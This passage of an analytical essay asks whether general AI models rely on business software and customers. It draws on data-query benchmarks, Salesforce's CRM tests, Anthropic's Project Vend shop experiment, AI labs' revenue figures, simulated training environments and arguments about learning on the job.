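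Kubik and Brook (2026), in *QueryData helps agents turn natural language into queries*, promise "near-100% accuracy" for Google's database tool. This looks ambitious because it is far above the scores on mixed sources, but it may be achievable for a database whose terms and typical questions a developer has described in advance.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what managers ask. Ma and colleagues excluded questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single correct answer. The analyst who traced the garden chain's fall in charcoal sales to a late delivery was answering a question of that sort.

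### How much does the business software contribute?

The general model is only part of these systems, and on some tests the software around it greatly affects the score. On Spider 2.0-Snow, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.78% with the standard agent from XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark, and 61.43% with an agent from the food-delivery company Meituan. People who know databases well can evidently get much better results from the same model.

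In other tests, the model accounted for more of the performance. Google Cloud scored 76.13 in a BIRD category that restricts such helper software, only about four points below Gemini-SQL2's overall record. On DataSpace, scores ranged from 28.54% to 66.34% across models using the same agent, but only from 30.98% to 46.34% across agents using the same model.

So BI expertise still makes general models better at answering questions about databases, but Meituan's agent would not help Claude with an unrelated task such as understanding a lease.

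### Can a general model run a business?

Answering questions is only part of office work. CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark Salesforce's researchers released in 2025, tests agents on nineteen kinds of task in sales, service and price quotations, using the customer records of a simulated company. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when given all the details at the start, and about 35% when they had to ask the user for some of them. They almost never recognized confidential information unless their instructions mentioned confidentiality.

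Models have improved since then. Ma and colleagues adapted 13 questions from CRMArena-Pro for DAB. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75% of them correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each answered just under 70%. But these questions are about records and involve no conversation with a customer, so the results don't measure how far the 35% score has risen.

Salesforce's *From Hype to Trust* (2025) reports that agents succeeded less than 65% of the time on the earlier CRMArena, and argues that businesses need purpose-built systems, the idea behind the company's "Enterprise General Intelligence". Salesforce sells purpose-built agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The later scores on DAB came from general models with general-purpose tools.

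For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop selling real goods in its San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers by e-mail and chatted with customers, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts.

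In a second phase, with newer models, the shop mostly made money. Anthropic credited part of the improvement to ordinary business tools and routines. The agent got a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It was still easily persuaded. At one point it was ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered later, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

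Both phases used models that are now out of date, so they are poor evidence of what the best models can do, but they are better evidence on whether general models come out of business software or go into it. The general model could already negotiate and search for unusual products, and simple business software then helped it stop selling at a loss.

### Do the laboratories depend on business customers?

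The supply claim could still be true, since it requires only that business use provides much of the money, tasks or data. The money is the easiest of these to check, although the laboratories usually quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve.

Of the AI developers, Anthropic most clearly depends on business customers. In October 2025 it said they provided about 80% of its revenue, and in February 2026 it put its annualised revenue at $14 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the 80% share still held, business customers would account for about $52 billion of that.

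OpenAI has a larger consumer business. Its finance chief put annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and in March 2026 the company said that business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue. In late September Axios reported, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A report six or seven weeks earlier had put it just above $40 billion, so the higher figure needs confirmation from the company.

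Only part of business revenue comes from BI, because companies pay for help with programming, customer service and documents as well as data analysis. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had an annualised revenue above $2.5 billion in February 2026.

By a rough calculation, data questions would provide a modest share of AI developers' revenue. Grok 4.5 cost about 17 cents per task on DataSpace. If a million companies each asked 1,000 such questions a month, they would spend about $2 billion a year, or 3% of the revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic alone. The numbers of companies and questions are guesses, and prices change quickly, but BI would have to be used very heavily to pay for the development of general models by itself.

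Rising revenue doesn't prove dependence either. Better models attract more customers, so revenue and ability would rise together even if the laboratories could have raised the same money elsewhere. The order of events is more informative. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 with money from donors and investors before it began selling access to its models in June 2020, so business use did not produce the first broadly capable language models.

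Later models cost far more, and the case for dependence is stronger for them. Much of the money still comes from investors, who put $122 billion into OpenAI in a funding round completed in March 2026. But investors who put in that much expect customers to pay eventually. If companies stopped buying, Anthropic would soon struggle to finance another generation of models, while OpenAI would still have its consumers and Google could still use its advertising profits. The supply claim is therefore much truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI or Google.

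Adoption figures are weaker evidence, because they show only how many companies are trying the technology. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may keep paying for a while in the hope of a return, but the flat figure suggests the revenue is less secure than its growth implies.

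### Practising in copies of office software

Business also supplies training tasks, although most are simulated. Developers build a working copy of an e-mail program, an online shop or a customer database, fill it with invented records, and train a model on it.

Suppose a model must refund a customer for three damp bags of charcoal and correct the stock record. When it has finished, a program checks that £24 was refunded, that the stock figure fell by three, and that nothing else changed. Each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so if four of sixteen attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, giving successful attempts 0.75 and failures −0.25, then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the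 task. Developers therefore constantly need new tasks of the right difficulty.

Companies are doing this on a large scale but keep most of the details secret. Start-ups have built copies of Amazon's shop, Gmail and an airline's booking site as training environments. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. DeepSeek, which has published more detail, used over 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks, many of them generated by AI, for its V3.2 model in late 2025.

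Training on business software is more likely to lead to general intelligence if the skills carry over to other work. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested this in early 2026 with a simulated customer-support department. After training there, an open model's success rate on new tasks in the same department rose from about 25% to 37%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three tests by other developers, including one set in a different shop. The skills did transfer, but from one kind of tool use to another. A gain in physics or in reading leases would be stronger evidence of general intelligence. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in good results.

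These environments are good evidence that developers depend on business tasks as a template for training, but not that they depend on business customers, because contractors can design a fake refund without ever seeing a real one. Developers could also have copied something other than office work. To test whether office work is necessary, a laboratory would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with office environments and the other with an equal amount of practice at something else, and compare them on unrelated tasks.

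### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, has argued that all this rehearsal is a sign of weakness. People don't need a training course for every piece of office software, because they pick it up at work. In essays published in 2025, he said that language models' inability to learn this way was a main reason they had not replaced more office workers. A new employee may be of little use in her first month, but she remembers corrections, notices what goes wrong and gradually learns how the company works. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but usually doesn't carry it over to the next one.

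Patel expects dramatic consequences if developers solve this problem. Copies of one model could work in many different jobs and return what they learned to a shared model. A buyer at the garden chain might see an important supplier go bankrupt once in ten years. A model working for 10,000 such companies would encounter about 1,000 such bankruptcies a year, and every copy could learn from all of them. In effect, one system would be learning every job at once, and it could become extremely capable without any further advance in its design.

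This is the best argument for the data part of the supply claim, because contractors could not invent everything the copies would learn. It doesn't support the combination claim, since the copies would already be general.

One considerable technical obstacle is that a neural network tends to lose some of what it knew when developers train it on new material. Many products therefore leave the model unchanged and save notes for it to read later. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* describes a version of this in which a large model works through sample tasks and writes a library of reusable functions, which a smaller, faster model then uses on new questions. Saved notes work well when the next task resembles the last one, but they are a poor substitute for experience in jobs that people find hard to describe.

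The model would also have to learn the right lesson. It could get the effect of a discount wrong, as the chain's dashboard did, and copying the mistake to 10,000 companies wouldn't correct it. Some lessons apply to only one company. The garden chain may want its charcoal delivered early because one stockroom floods in the evening, but early delivery would be bad advice for everybody else.

Contracts are a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and many companies would refuse to buy without that promise. The chain's data, perhaps including the terms it had obtained from a supplier, would train the same model that its rivals rent. The chain might agree in return for a lower price, or if its own copy of the model sent back only changes to the model and not the records. But researchers have shown that such changes can sometimes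 reveal the data used to produce them.

Consumers have weaker protection than companies, because both laboratories may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. For now, consumers may therefore be supplying more usable data than companies that pay far more.

A narrow form of pooled learning already exists in programming. The code editor Cursor suggests the next piece of code, records whether programmers accept it, and uses their choices to train the next version of its suggestion model. In 2025 it was collecting this feedback from hundreds of millions of suggestions a day and could release a new version within hours. This works because programmers accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, whereas the garden chain will need years to find out whether it should have signed the lease.
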